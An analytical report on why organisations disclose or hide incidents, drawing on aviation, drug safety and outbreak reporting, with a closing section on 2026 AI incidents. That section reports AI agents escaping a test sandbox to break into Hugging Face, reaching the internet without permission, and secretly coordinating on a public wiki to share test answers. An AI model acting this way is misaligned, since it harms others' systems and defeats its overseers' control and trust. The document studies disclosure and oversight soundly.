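In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the ASRS waiver as well. Bond complained that it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the FAA completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they came close to a violation. After protests, the FAA kept the waiver, which had previously covered everyone involved in an incident, but limited it to the person who filed the report. Reporting still grew enormously over the following decades, so it evidently did not depend on the broader immunity.

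Two European cases are better evidence of cause and effect, because in each one reports fell sharply after a single event. In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of the reports it held. The next year it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors. In the Netherlands, prosecutors took three controllers to court over a 1998 near miss at Schiphol airport, where a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. The court did not punish the controllers, but reports from Dutch controllers fell by half, according to Moxon at the aviation news site FlightGlobal.

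Denmark's parliament responded in 2001 with a law that made reporting compulsory, kept the reports secret and protected reporters from prosecution. Pilots' reports then rose by more than 75 per cent within two years, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Much of that rise could have come from making reports compulsory, so the earlier fall is better evidence of the effect of confidentiality.

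No hostile state was exploiting Danish or Dutch reports, yet exposure to the press and public was apparently enough to halve reporting in Denmark. A rise in reporting through a confidential channel, one of the five signs of a geopolitical cause, is therefore weak evidence of such a cause by itself.

### Why the number of reports does not measure danger

European reports of runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission, rose from 55 in 1999 to 543 in 2004. Incursions that carried a real risk became less common over the same period, according to FlightGlobal's *Eurocontrol most concerned about lack of reporting culture in some member states*. Learmount noted that Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, attributed a further rise in 2005 to greater willingness to report. The number of reports can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety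 or secrecy. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 39 per cent fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019, almost certainly because the pandemic had grounded so many flights.

The body that publishes the count may also have an interest in keeping it low. In 1981 the US government dismissed about three-quarters of its air traffic controllers after a strike. The FAA then frequently cited a fall in reports of near collisions as evidence that flying was at least as safe as before. Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*, recounts how a consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many had never entered the database. Near collisions had been rising all along, and the FAA eventually raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984.

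The FAA's inquiry found that some reports had not reached headquarters and that inspectors never investigated others, so the undercount may have resulted from poor administration rather than concealment. Either way, it helped the agency in a domestic dispute. Even the corrected figures measured danger poorly. Pilots reported 758 near collisions in 1985, but the 24 actual collisions that year were the second-lowest total in two decades.

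### Rules between states

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets rules for crash investigations in Annex 13 to its founding convention. Investigations are meant only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each appoint a representative, so American investigators usually take part when an American-built airliner crashes abroad.

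These representatives must give the lead country all the relevant information they have and may not reveal findings without its consent. The lead country should publish a final report within a year if it can. Otherwise, it should publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the crash. Annex 13 therefore lets the lead country share crash data with a rival's investigators while keeping control of publication. But ICAO cannot force a country to publish, and countries may notify it that their own practices differ from its standards.

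Most dangerous events never lead to an Annex 13 investigation, but European reporting law covers many of them. In the mid-2000s, according to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol blamed poor reporting on the lack of legal protection, in most European states, for people who reported events. EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, engineers, controllers and some other staff to report listed types of event within 72 hours. Their organisations then have another 72 hours to notify the national authority. People can report other hazards voluntarily in the same system. The regulation protects people from punishment by their employers for honest mistakes, but not for wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. National authorities send the reports to a shared European database.

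These protections mainly cover individuals. They give an airline, a manufacturer or a government much less reason to report its own failures.

### China Eastern Flight MU5735

On 21 March 2022, a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737-800 dived from about 29,000 feet into the ground in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. China led the investigation. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part because the aircraft was built in the US, and its laboratory in Washington extracted data from the flight recorders.

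Two years after the 2022 China Eastern crash, China had still not given a cause, according to Chen's *CAAC Yet To Provide Clarity On 2022 China Eastern 737 Crash*. AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns* reported that the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) later rejected a public request for information. The CAAC's 2025 reply warned that disclosure could "endanger national security and social stability", according to Insurance Business' *Chinese authorities accused of cover-up over China Eastern crash*, which cites The Times.

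Instead, the NTSB released its files in the United States on 29 April 2026 under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Bloomberg (2026), they show that someone deliberately cut off the fuel to the engines at 29,000 feet. Some analysts think the control data show one pilot fighting another, but neither the NTSB nor the CAAC has confirmed this. As of May 2026, China had published no final report.

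The release should not have surprised the CAAC, because an NTSB official had e-mailed it in March 2024 to point out that the United States had registered differences from Annex 13's two secrecy rules. The e-mail appears in *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA*, an unofficial online copy of the released material. *China Eastern MU5735*, a post on the aviation blog Fliegerfaust, explains that American law favours release with narrow exemptions, whereas Chinese law allows officials to refuse on grounds of national security or social stability.

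This case does not fit the geopolitical explanation well. China told the public very little, but it gave access in confidence to investigators from the United States, its main rival. By the time the CAAC refused the request, the US government had held the recorder data for about three years, so refusing could have kept the data only from foreign media and the Chinese public.

The Chinese government seems to have worried more about its own public than about foreign rivals. Chinese platforms began removing posts about the NTSB's release within about 24 hours, according to Fliegerfaust, but this did not stop Americans from reading the files. China Eastern is state-owned, and a finding that one of its pilots had crashed the aircraft on purpose would embarrass the government at home even if it had no foreign rivals. The CAAC's mention of national security is weak evidence of its motives, since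 an official refusing for another reason could have given the same legal ground.

Friendly states have also disagreed over such findings. After EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed off Massachusetts in 1999, the NTSB attributed the crash to the relief first officer's actions, while Egypt, a close American partner, blamed a mechanical failure. National prestige can apparently make a government resist an unwelcome finding even when no rival is involved.

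### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing withheld information from its own country's regulator. Two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false sensor reading activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

The US House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had been under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's more fuel-efficient A320neo. One of the MAX's selling points was that pilots of older 737s could fly it without simulator training. Boeing had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each aircraft it sold to Southwest Airlines if regulators required such training. Attention to MCAS might have led regulators to require it.

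According to the committee, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about a change that allowed MCAS to operate at low speeds. As a result, US airlines' manuals and training materials did not mention MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

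The contest between Boeing and Airbus was also political. Governments on both sides supported their manufacturers, and the United States and the European Union fought over the subsidies at the World Trade Organization for some 17 years. But Boeing kept MCAS from the FAA, which had no reason to pass the information on, so fear of Airbus learning about it would not explain the secrecy. The cost of extra training and the risk of losing orders explain it much better, and Boeing would have had those motives even if Airbus had been an American company.

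The aftermath does show that a known safety failure can realistically lead a foreign government to impose a ban. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash and two days before the FAA did. It did not allow the aircraft back into commercial service until January 2023, more than two years after the United States.

China acted quickly and publicly over a fault in an American product, but has said little about a crash that a Chinese pilot may have caused. This resembles another of the five signs, a readiness to disclose whatever puts the blame on the rival. But the comparison is weak, because European regulators also grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and two similar crashes within five months were reason enough to ground it. China's long delay in lifting its ban looks more political, although the pandemic had also reduced the country's need for aircraft.

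### Why companies and states differ from pilots

Reporting can be nearly complete when nobody is to blame. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Pilots who have made a mistake fear punishment, but the FAA can promise not to punish them. Pilots are also exposed to the dangers they report, because they will fly the same approaches again.

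A manufacturer's executives share much less of that danger. They fear losing orders, and governments fear embarrassment, neither of which a regulator can prevent by waiving penalties. Immunity from fines would therefore do little to encourage disclosure by an AI company that was mainly worried about a competitor, foreign or domestic. A promise to keep its reports secret might do more, if the company believed it.

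CircleID's *Safe for Whom* argues that NASA can make such a promise credibly because it has no enforcement power and no commercial stake in the reports. Several proposals for reporting AI incidents copy this arrangement. An American agency could fill NASA's role for American companies, but it could hardly do so between the United States and China, since each country would distrust an agency controlled by the other.

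States can sometimes learn from each other's accidents without a shared body to hold the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began during the Cold War, publishes its anonymised reports for anyone to read, and 11.5 per cent of its early reports concerned military aviation. China set up its own confidential aviation system in 2004. The United States gives up very little by publishing, because a report about a confusing runway sign reveals almost nothing about who leads in technology. Aviation therefore can't show whether AI developers withhold incidents that would help a rival more often than equally embarrassing ones that wouldn't.

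Anonymity would be harder in AI than in aviation. NASA can hide a pilot among many thousands, partly by changing the name of the airport to "ZZZ", according to AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so an incident description detailed enough to be useful might easily identify the company.

AI companies are also more likely than pilots to be the only witnesses to their own incidents. As a reader commented on Accascina's article, controllers and radar operators can see what an aircraft does without a report. A pilot who says nothing may still be caught, and will then have no waiver. An AI developer whose own logs are the only record of an incident risks much less by staying silent, so the same waiver would give it much less reason to report.

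## Evidence from medicine: drug side effects and disease outbreaks

Like pilots, doctors who fail to report a drug's side effects have no foreign rival to fear. Governments that hide a disease outbreak are a closer match for the AI case, because a country that reports one can expect others to close their borders to its people and goods.

### How drug-safety reporting works

Clinical trials usually involve a few thousand people, too few to reveal a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000. Regulators therefore rely on reports about drugs already on sale. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days. Serious reactions include those that kill the patient or put them in hospital, and a reaction is unexpected if the drug's label does not mention it. The manufacturer generally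 has to report even if it doubts that the drug caused the reaction. The European Union also sets a 15-day limit for serious reactions.

Doctors and patients can voluntarily report side effects through the FDA's MedWatch programme, which Wei and Heim give as an example of one system with different forms for different groups. The FDA removes patients' names and puts the reports in a public database that competitors, lawyers and foreign journalists can search, although a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction. The law requires drug companies to report side effects too, so they regularly give damaging information to their rivals. Bommasani and colleagues recommend adverse-event reporting for AI as well.

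### Why most side effects go unreported

The standard estimate of how many adverse drug reactions go unreported comes from a 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir, which covered 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared voluntary reports with the reactions found by closer monitoring of hospitals or general practices. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 94 per cent.

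Serious reactions often go unreported too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Over six years, only 4 per cent of 674 episodes reached the national reporting programme. But at one Australian centre, staff reported 71.6 per cent of severe skin reactions, so the 94 per cent figure is a rough midpoint between very different settings.

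More recent reviews suggest that underreporting persists. *An Awareness of Pharmacovigilance Among Healthcare Professionals* (Putri, Ikawati and colleagues, 2023) describes reporting by health professionals as low. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a reaction.

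A doctor can report a reaction only after suspecting that the drug caused it, so the 94 per cent includes reactions that doctors never linked to the drug as well as those they suspected but did not report. These figures therefore do not measure concealment. Foreign rivalry can explain almost none of the missing reports, because doctors have no reason to care whether a foreign government reads the database.

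Researchers leave out harms they know about, too. In one assessment of trial reports in six leading medical journals, cited in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, 27.1 per cent of articles gave no information on severe adverse events, and 47.4 per cent did not say how many patients had withdrawn because of one. Manufacturers have stronger motives than doctors or researchers do, since the threat of lost sales and lawsuits is enough to make them hide harms. Some have disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators. *Why are there deadly drugs?* gives the example of dexfenfluramine, a slimming drug known to cause dangerously high blood pressure in the lungs.

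If AI developers failed to report nine in ten of their incidents, they would be reporting at about the same rate as doctors, so this would not by itself be evidence that rivalry discourages reporting.

### Foreign coverage of vaccine side effects

In 2021 Russia and China were exporting their own COVID-19 vaccines while Western regulators were publishing the side effects of Western ones, often within days. In January, Norway's medicines agency disclosed that 23 people, many of them frail and elderly, had died shortly after receiving the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Global Times reported that Chinese health experts wanted the vaccine suspended for the elderly. About a week later, a World Health Organization (WHO) committee concluded that the deaths were in line with what would be expected among frail, elderly people.

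The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, reported in April 2021 that Russian and Chinese state media were undermining trust in Western vaccines while promoting their own. It accused Chinese outlets of running sensational headlines about selected side effects without context. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research group, had studied about 35,000 Twitter posts by Russian, Chinese and Iranian officials and state media, and found that Russian accounts were the most negative about Western vaccines. Much of the material concerned real deaths and reactions, but the accounts misled readers by leaving out how rare these events were or that nobody had established a cause.

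Western regulators kept disclosing possible side effects. In March 2021, Denmark and Norway suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of reports of unusual blood clots. In April, the United States paused Johnson & Johnson's after six clotting cases among nearly seven million doses. Both decisions gave hostile media far better material than the Norwegian deaths had. If regulators had strongly feared propaganda, they probably wouldn't have announced such rare events so quickly. Foreign coverage may still have had some effect, because nobody outside the agencies knows what they considered publishing and didn't, and no study seems to have measured it.

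Silence would not have offered much protection anyway, because propagandists can invent a scandal without waiting for a disclosure. The US military ran a covert campaign in the Philippines to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine, as the Pentagon later acknowledged. Some of its messages suggested to Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatine.

In 2021 Petersen, Bor and colleagues published experiments in which more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read either vague, reassuring messages about a COVID-19 vaccine or messages that openly described its good or bad features. Openness about drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and encouraged belief in conspiracy theories. So a regulator that had been vague to avoid giving Global Times a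 story would probably have lost trust at home without increasing vaccinations. The experiments did not include foreign propaganda, which might change the result.

### The duty to report outbreaks

Governments have negotiated over outbreak reporting since 1851, when they held the first international conference on cholera. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* identifies the two principles that emerged: countries should report disease early, and other countries should limit the harm their response does to trade. The second principle makes countries more willing to follow the first. From 1951, WHO rules required countries to report cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours. WHO had no power to enforce these rules, and countries often stayed silent because they feared other countries would overreact, according to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious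 diseases*.

The 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) exposed another weakness, because WHO could not warn its other members without China's consent. Ge (2025) recounts in *Empowered by Information* that a system for scanning news reports alerted WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China on 27 November 2002. China dismissed WHO's request for details. WHO asked again on 10 February 2003, after reports in the Hong Kong media, and China confirmed an outbreak but said it was under control. By the time WHO issued its first global alert on 12 March, hospital staff in Hong Kong, Singapore and Hanoi were falling ill.

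The revised International Health Regulations took effect in June 2007 and bind 196 countries. They cover any event that might become an international emergency, whatever the disease. Governments must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing such an event. If a government will not cooperate, WHO can now publish information from unofficial sources, and its director-general can declare an emergency without that government's agreement.

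But WHO still can't stop other countries from imposing bans. During the West African Ebola epidemic, more than 30 per cent of governments went against its travel recommendations, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. WHO's own announcements may even prompt restrictions. *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues, 2022) found that more states closed their borders after WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency and then a pandemic.

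The same thing happened in 2026. WHO declared an Ebola emergency in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda on 17 May. The next day the United States announced a ban on most foreign visitors from those two countries and South Sudan, as Scientific American (2026) reported. On 20 May WHO's emergency committee said there was no reason for travel restrictions, according to DPA's *WHO* (2026). The United States extended its ban to permanent residents two days later.

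Fifteen countries soon had restrictions of some kind, according to Health Policy Watch's *Africa CDC chief condemns Ebola travel restrictions*. South Sudan faced them despite having no suspected cases. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that such measures "discourage transparency", as quoted in Ada Derana's *WHO urges countries to reconsider travel restrictions amid Ebola outbreak*. South Sudan's treatment slightly complicates that argument, because a country that may face restrictions over a neighbour's outbreak gains less by hiding its own.

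### Do bans make governments hide outbreaks?

Governments may report an outbreak late because they lack the laboratories to identify the disease or because they prefer not to disclose it. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) compared these explanations using data on how quickly governments reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found that both inability and unwillingness led to delays. Worsnop concludes that better surveillance may not be enough to speed up reporting unless reporting also does governments less economic and political harm.

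Meningitis in Africa is closer to a natural experiment, because the consequences of reporting it changed twice. After a 1987 outbreak at the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, at $55 a dose, and reportedly concentrated its checks on travellers from countries where the disease was common. A government that reported meningitis could therefore make the pilgrimage harder for its citizens. Reporting began to bring help after another large outbreak in 1996, when WHO set up a scheme that supplied subsidised vaccine to countries whose reported cases passed an epidemic threshold.

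Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, tracked whether each of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases in a given year. After the Saudi rules began, the share of countries reporting fell by about 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. Once reporting brought vaccines, the share rose by about 6 points a year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no comparable changes.

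The fall was concentrated outside the "meningitis belt", a group of 21 countries with a long history of outbreaks. A country in the belt that suddenly reported no cases would have aroused suspicion, whereas its neighbours outside the belt could stay silent and others would believe they had no cases. This fits the theory of disclosure, in which silence works only when the audience can't be sure there is anything to hide.

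Vaccination might have reduced the disease itself, but Laxminarayan and colleagues point out that reports should then have fallen just as sharply in the worst-affected countries. They also warn that this type of study can't prove causation. The fall is less certain than the rise, and it shrinks to 3.4 points when measles is the comparison. Both policy changes followed large epidemics, so some of the fall after 1987 may reflect an epidemic ending. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that foreign restrictions reduce reporting and foreign help increases it. However, Saudi Arabia was not a geopolitical rival of most of these countries, and it was trying to protect pilgrims.

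### When political alignment matters

Ge's study is the most relevant to geopolitics, because it asks whether a country's relations with the great powers affect what it reports. It begins with a model of a government that must decide whether to report a severe outbreak. Powerful countries, such as the United States and its main allies, respond to the news with aid and with a ban on travel or trade. Their response depends on how closely the reporting country is integrated with them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Once they are sure that the outbreak is severe:

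aid = (1 + integration) / cost of aid

ban = (1 − integration) / cost of a ban

A ban on a close partner also hurts the country that imposes it, so close partners receive more aid and milder bans. Suppose an outbreak does damage of 1 if nobody helps, the cost of aid is 4, and the cost of a ban is 2. A country with integration of 0.5 that reports an outbreak receives aid worth 0.375 and loses 0.25 from a ban. Its total loss is 0.875, compared with 1 if it stays silent, so it does better to report. A country with integration of 0.1 would receive only 0.275 in aid and lose 0.45 from a ban. Its total loss from reporting would be 1.175, so it stays silent.

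The 2007 reform changes the second country's decision. If WHO is willing to announce the outbreak anyway, the government will suffer the ban whether or not it reports, and staying silent would also slightly damage its reputation, so it reports. The model predicts that giving WHO this power will increase reporting mainly by isolated countries, because integrated ones were already reporting.

Ge tested this by counting the outbreak reports that WHO published about each country before and after the reform. Reports increased for countries politically distant from the United States and its allies, but not for countries distant from China or Russia. One interpretation is that governments with poor relations with the United States had been hiding outbreaks before the reform because they expected harsh treatment. If so, the result would be evidence that geopolitical rivalry discourages disclosure.

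The evidence has weaknesses. WHO publishes the reports that Ge counts, so an increase could partly reflect WHO's new freedom to publish rather than greater honesty by governments. The reform also widened the range of diseases that countries had to report and required them to improve their surveillance, and both changes could have increased the number of reports. The model also assumes that every country loses the same amount from a given ban, although a country that trades little with the West would presumably lose less.

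### Evidence that capacity matters more

Officials who do the reporting tend to give more ordinary reasons for delay. *Identifying barriers to notification of terrestrial and aquatic animal diseases in Asia-Pacific* (Ernst, 2025) surveyed officials who notify the World Organisation for Animal Health about livestock and fish diseases. Such reports can quickly lead to export bans. Of 136 officials, 82 gave usable answers. Their organisations' capability and knowledge together explained 37.3 per cent of the variation in how firmly they intended to report. Trust in trading partners had no detectable effect, even though the study treated lost trade as the main risk of reporting.

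The result challenges the idea that bans cause silence, but the survey measured intentions. An official responsible for reporting diseases may intend to report an outbreak and then be overruled by a minister. Ernst also cites an analysis of animal disease reports from 2005 to 2021, in which governments took a median of four days after laboratory confirmation to notify the organisation. High-income countries took three days and low-income countries eight. Waiting for test results does not explain this difference, because the delay was measured from confirmation, but the slower countries may have had fewer staff to prepare the reports.

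Talwar, Griffith and colleagues asked 56 field epidemiologists what prevents people from reporting human outbreaks (*The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, 2026). The table shows the share who said each barrier had a high impact.

| Barrier | Share reporting a high impact |
|---|---|
| Too few staff | 50.0% |
| Too few resources to detect outbreaks | 48.2% |
| Fear of punishment or blame | 42.9% |
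| Fear of media exposure | 41.1% |
| Pressure not to report | 39.3% |
| Fear of economic damage | 35.7% |

Lack of staff and equipment ranked first among the barriers to reporting outbreaks, followed closely by several forms of fear. One epidemiologist said that a town did not want to declare a cholera outbreak because it depended on tourists. Another said that a province had blocked a report of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, because the head of the provincial hospital could get into trouble. Most of the fears concerned local superiors, politicians and businesses, not foreign governments. But some national governments also waited until their response was under way before telling WHO, despite the 24-hour rule. Talwar and colleagues suggest that these governments may have wanted to avoid travel or trade restrictions.

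The sample was small and made up of volunteers, so the differences between the lower rows of the table mean very little. Only three more people chose media exposure than chose economic damage. *Barriers and facilitators of infectious disease outbreak reporting*, a larger review by Talwar, Sayeed and colleagues, covered 151 studies and found substantial evidence for technical barriers but less for most others. That may be partly because missing laboratories are easier to count than suppressed reports.

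### South Africa and Omicron

On 25 November 2021, South African scientists announced that they had found a coronavirus variant with unusually many mutations. Britain said the same evening that it would stop flights from South Africa and five nearby countries. The European Union and the United States announced restrictions the next day, when WHO named the variant Omicron. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

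Omicron had already spread beyond South Africa before the country announced it. Dutch scientists later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States did so at the end of the month, when Omicron was spreading quickly in both countries. South Africa lost much of its peak tourist season because its scientists had looked carefully and reported quickly, while a country with poor surveillance would have had nothing to announce.

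The governments that punished South Africa were important trading partners and had broadly good relations with it. They were trying to keep out a virus and reassure their own voters, not to weaken a rival. A foreign government can therefore deter disclosure without geopolitical rivalry.

South Africa did not stop reporting after the bans, either. In April 2022 its scientists announced two more variants, BA.4 and BA.5. They worked in an international network that routinely published genetic sequences, and their reputations depended on finding new variants first. The government would have found it hard to silence them even if it had wanted to. Nobody knows whether the bans made other governments less willing to report.

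### Which foreign reactions should worry an AI developer

The effect of bans on disclosure is better documented than the effect of hostile coverage. Worsnop's data, the meningitis reports and, less directly, Ge's study all suggest that governments report less when they expect foreign restrictions. No comparable study links foreign propaganda to reduced disclosure, and vaccine regulators kept disclosing despite it. The epidemiologists' fear of media exposure is some evidence that hostile coverage also discourages disclosure, but the survey did not ask about foreign media, and the interviews suggest that local politicians were mostly worried about their standing at home.

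A foreign ban costs an AI company more if it has many customers in the country that imposes it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so a Chinese ban would cost them little in direct sales. A ban in the European Union, Japan or India would cost them much more. If American developers are hiding incidents because they fear foreign penalties, they probably fear penalties from friendly governments, and would still fear them if the rivalry with China ended. A Chinese developer that sells widely in the West has more reason than American developers to fear a geopolitical rival's response.

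Outbreaks also provide little evidence about whether disclosure leads rivals to pursue a technology, because news of a disease reveals no technological lead. They show only how fear of punishment affects disclosure. Help can offset that fear, as subsidised vaccines apparently did for meningitis, and it doesn't increase pursuit the way rewards for AI warnings do in Ding's model.

Ge's results suggest that isolated governments reported more once they expected WHO to reveal their outbreaks anyway. This points to a very different remedy from the confidentiality that worked in aviation. It depends on outsiders detecting hidden outbreaks, which sick travellers and local news reports often make possible. AI developers are often the only witnesses to their own incidents, so they have less reason to expect exposure.

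## The record of 2026: which AI incidents were disclosed, when and by whom

An AI developer may be the only one who knows what its agents do on its own machines, but an agent that reaches the internet leaves traces on other people's machines. In 2026, the owner of a damaged system, a group of outside researchers and the Australian government each told the public about an incident before OpenAI did. The table lists the main incidents at American developers, with all dates in 2026.

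| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | 24 May–2 July | Unknown; reportedly weeks before 4 September | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | Mid-August | 24 September | Australian government |
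| 19 published misalignment cases (OpenAI) | Mostly May and June; the latest on 6 October | Often months later | Mostly 16 September to mid-October | Mostly OpenAI |
| Three intrusions during tests (Anthropic) | Before 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| A fourth intrusion (Anthropic) | Before 9 September | Between 30 July and 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Intrusion during a test (Meta) | By August | Unclear | August | Unclear |
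| Intrusions at three companies (Google) | By September | Unclear | September | Unclear |

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend in July, during a test of their hacking ability that should have kept them off the internet. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. It knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

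On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity on its network. By the next day it had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the breach. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, according to the timeline in its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The detection lag was eight days. The disclosure lag was two days from the alert, or one day from when OpenAI connected its agents to the breach.

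That was fast, but OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it would probably have identified the source soon anyway.

The eight-day figure also depends on the date from which one counts. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken control of an internal server, but the leaders in charge did not realise that agents were using it to communicate. Testing resumed on 7 July.

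OpenAI took 24 days to tell the public, counting from the June alert, or about eight weeks, counting from late May. Someone at the company had noticed the problem, but the people who could have disclosed it were apparently unaware of it. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The delay looks like a result of poor internal communication rather than fear of a rival.

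OpenAI was quicker to report in confidence. On 6 July, a day after its responders found the damage, it told the maker of the server software about the flaw its agents had exploited. Security teams routinely do this, so the speed is weak evidence about whether OpenAI feared foreign rivals. But the report does show that a company can warn the people who need to fix a flaw long before it discloses anything publicly.

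OpenAI's public statements also signalled its progress to rivals. On 21 July the company attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had already released, and to "an even more capable pre-release model". In August it published a long technical account of what its agents had achieved. In Ding's model, this is the information an advanced laboratory most wants to hide from a rival. OpenAI could have admitted responsibility without mentioning an unreleased model, so it either didn't much fear pursuit by rivals or thought the publicity was worth the risk.

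Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical account. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, said that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed access to data on only one week of the agents' activity. According to METR (2026), whose account is more favorable to OpenAI, the company shared fuller records in mid-August after METR pointed out gaps. But METR still listed whether the breach was "part of a broader pattern" as an open question, which Casar, a Democratic congressman, pointed out in a letter to OpenAI.

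### The German wiki

Nine days later, on 4 September, four outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had spent weeks leaving each other messages on DseWiki, a dormant German website for programmers. The agents were taking a timed test and shared answers so that other agents could finish it.

The agents first tried to edit German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak. A human moderator began deleting their posts on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, then stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June. If so, someone at OpenAI may have known about the wiki two and a half months before the public did, though the agents may have stopped only because the test ended.

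News coverage gives several totals for these incidents, some of them easily confused. The researchers found about 18,000 posts, while Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. The larger figure may include posts on related wikis, although The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* assigns all 18,000 to a single site. The figure of 17,000 refers to a different incident, the July break-in, which Hugging Face reconstructed from that many recorded events. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the agents in the break-in exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's internal server.

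OpenAI says it overlooked the Medicare access for two months, but it apparently knew about the wiki incident and did not publish it. Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. If so, they probably already knew about the wiki when METR published its open question. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident after the Reuters story but did not say when it had learned of it. The time between discovery and disclosure is therefore unknown, but 103 days passed between the first successful edit and publication.

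OpenAI said that it had treated the wiki incident as an example of misalignment, like others it had already shared, and the Hugging Face incident as a security incident. The distinction is reasonable, because the wiki's owner suffered a nuisance and Hugging Face suffered a break-in. It also meant that only the Hugging Face incident, whose victim was likely to complain, had an established procedure for disclosure.

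Keeping quiet prevented public attention for a few weeks, but it would not have hidden much from a foreign intelligence service. Willison asks why OpenAI would try to cover up something anyone could read on the public internet. The researchers found it by asking Kimi K3, a Chinese-made AI model, what kinds of websites an agent might be able to write to, and a capable rival could have done the same.

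OpenAI did make one confidential report. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. If OpenAI sent it before journalists exposed the incident on 4 September, the company had told a regulator without telling the public. A company afraid of foreign rivals might do this, although fear of bad publicity would have the same effect. If OpenAI sent the report later, it had told neither the regulator nor the public before the journalists exposed the incident.

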